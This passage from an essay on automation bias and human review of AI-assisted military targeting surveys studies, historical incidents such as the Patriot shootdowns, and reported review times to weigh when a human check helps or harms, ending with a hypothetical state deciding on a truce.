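Keeping a person in the decision helps only if she is willing and able to disagree with the machine. Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested this in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), which reports two simulated drone warfare experiments with more than 550 participants. Participants saw a rapid series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one again without its mark and decided whether to attack. A robot then gave them advice, and they could change their decision. The advice was random, but when it contradicted their decision, participants reversed it in most cases. They were right about 70 per cent of the time before the advice and only about half the time after it.

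The participants were not soldiers and had to rely mostly on memory, so trained officers with better information might resist bad advice more often. But experienced people can also follow bad advice. In 1998, Kathleen Mosier and colleagues gave professional airline pilots in a flight simulator a false engine-fire message that the other instruments contradicted. All the pilots who received it shut down the engine.

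People may also fail to notice what a machine misses. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka and colleagues asked 80 students to monitor a simulated flight. Students without an automated aid responded to 97 per cent of the events the aid would have missed, but those who had it responded to 59 per cent. When the aid recommended a wrong action, students followed it about two thirds of the time, although accurate instruments in front of them showed the mistake.

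The tendency varies with people's experience of AI. For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Horowitz and Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst. They reported that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little relied on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on a new system might therefore leave officers more confident in it than they should be.

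The clearest case outside the laboratory is from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when an American Patriot missile battery classified a British Tornado aircraft as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide and fired, killing both airmen aboard. Ten days later, another Patriot missile killed an American navy pilot. People had the authority to stop these attacks, but they had little time and no good independent reason to doubt the system's output.

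Reported review times suggest that armies sometimes allow even less. By Abraham's disputed account, the Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly checking whether the target was a man. They told him that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases. Katrina Manson reported for Bloomberg in 2024 that an American targeting officer could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with the Maven software and 30 without it. At those rates, the average time per target falls from two minutes to 45 seconds.

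How long a careful review takes depends on whether the reviewer can see the relevant fact for herself or has to reconstruct the software's reasons. An officer may need only a few seconds to confirm that a vehicle in an open field is a tank. But twenty seconds is far too short to establish that a man belongs to a militia, and confirming that he is a man is almost no evidence that he does.

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, a French researcher quoted in Arab News, asks what supervision would ensure that operators exercise their own judgement instead of acting as a "rubber stamp". Jean-Marc Rickli, another analyst in the same report, complains that the Geneva talks leave out most of the software that proposes targets. If he is right, a future treaty could require a human decision in every attack but have little effect on the kind of review that Abraham and Manson describe.

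These studies involve quick identifications, and a cabinet considering a truce would have longer to think. But it might still depend on machines, if less obviously. Lisanne Bainbridge argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating a process leaves people the hardest tasks while taking away the practice they need to do them well. Generals who had let software plan every operation for a year might no longer know enough about the war to question the software's reports on it. State D's ministers would then still decide whether to make peace, but from summaries that nobody around them could challenge.

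### When a human check does harm

Defenders of autonomous weapons can also use much of this evidence. If a tired officer approves every recommendation on the screen, her approval adds delay and very little protection. She may also make matters worse by overruling a correct recommendation. When the American cruiser shot down the Iranian airliner in 1988, its radar system had correctly recorded the aircraft climbing, but some of the crew reported that it was descending towards them.

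Human checks can also leave people undefended. In May 1987 an Iraqi aircraft fired two missiles at the American frigate *Stark* in the Persian Gulf, killing 37 sailors. The ship had a Phalanx gun that could have fired at the missiles automatically, but the crew had left it on standby. In Sderot, an Israeli town beside Gaza, residents have about 15 seconds to reach shelter after a rocket warning. An officer who took ten seconds to approve each interception would use most of that time.

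In 2024 Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published an analysis of 106 experiments on people working with AI. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, and the losses were concentrated in tasks that involved making decisions. But where people alone did better than AI alone, the combination tended to do better than either. A human check is therefore most likely to add error where the machine already makes better decisions than people do. Nobody has shown that machines make better decisions than people about ending wars, so these experiments give no reason to remove people from those decisions.

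The harm done by each kind of mistake also matters. Suppose State D's software proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 50 would be wrong. A reviewer stops 20 of the 50, but she also rejects 38 of the 950 good ones. If the proposals are to bomb gun positions, her review may be well worth having, because State D can usually attack a gun later, while a wrong strike could kill a family. If they are to intercept missiles, her rejections let 38 missiles through. Many of the mistakes she prevents would only have wasted an interceptor, but some could have killed an aircrew, as happened with the Tornado. State D could reduce that danger by limiting automatic fire to objects whose speed and path no aircraft could match.

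The complaint about delay seldom applies to planned attacks. If State D wanted to attack 1,000 targets a day, the rate that Rickli gives for American strikes on Iran, and spent ten minutes reviewing each, the reviews would take about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 officers working eight-hour shifts. An army able to carry out that many attacks could supply 21 officers. Some targets would move before the review ended, and others would need much more than ten minutes, but in most cases an army that spends only 20 seconds on a review does so by choice, not because the enemy forces it to.

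Delay can also be deadly at the end of a war. Negotiators signed the armistice of 11 November 1918 shortly after five in the morning, but it took effect only at eleven, and by one count more than 2,700 men died that day. Machines could have stopped fighting within minutes of the signing. This is a good reason to automate carrying out a truce, but the negotiators still had to decide whether to sign the armistice.

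State D can train another 21 officers to review targets, but more staff would not solve the problem for the largest decisions, because it has only one cabinet. Its ministers can give State A's offer proper attention only if their subordinates settle most other questions without them and recognise the few questions that could change the course of the war.
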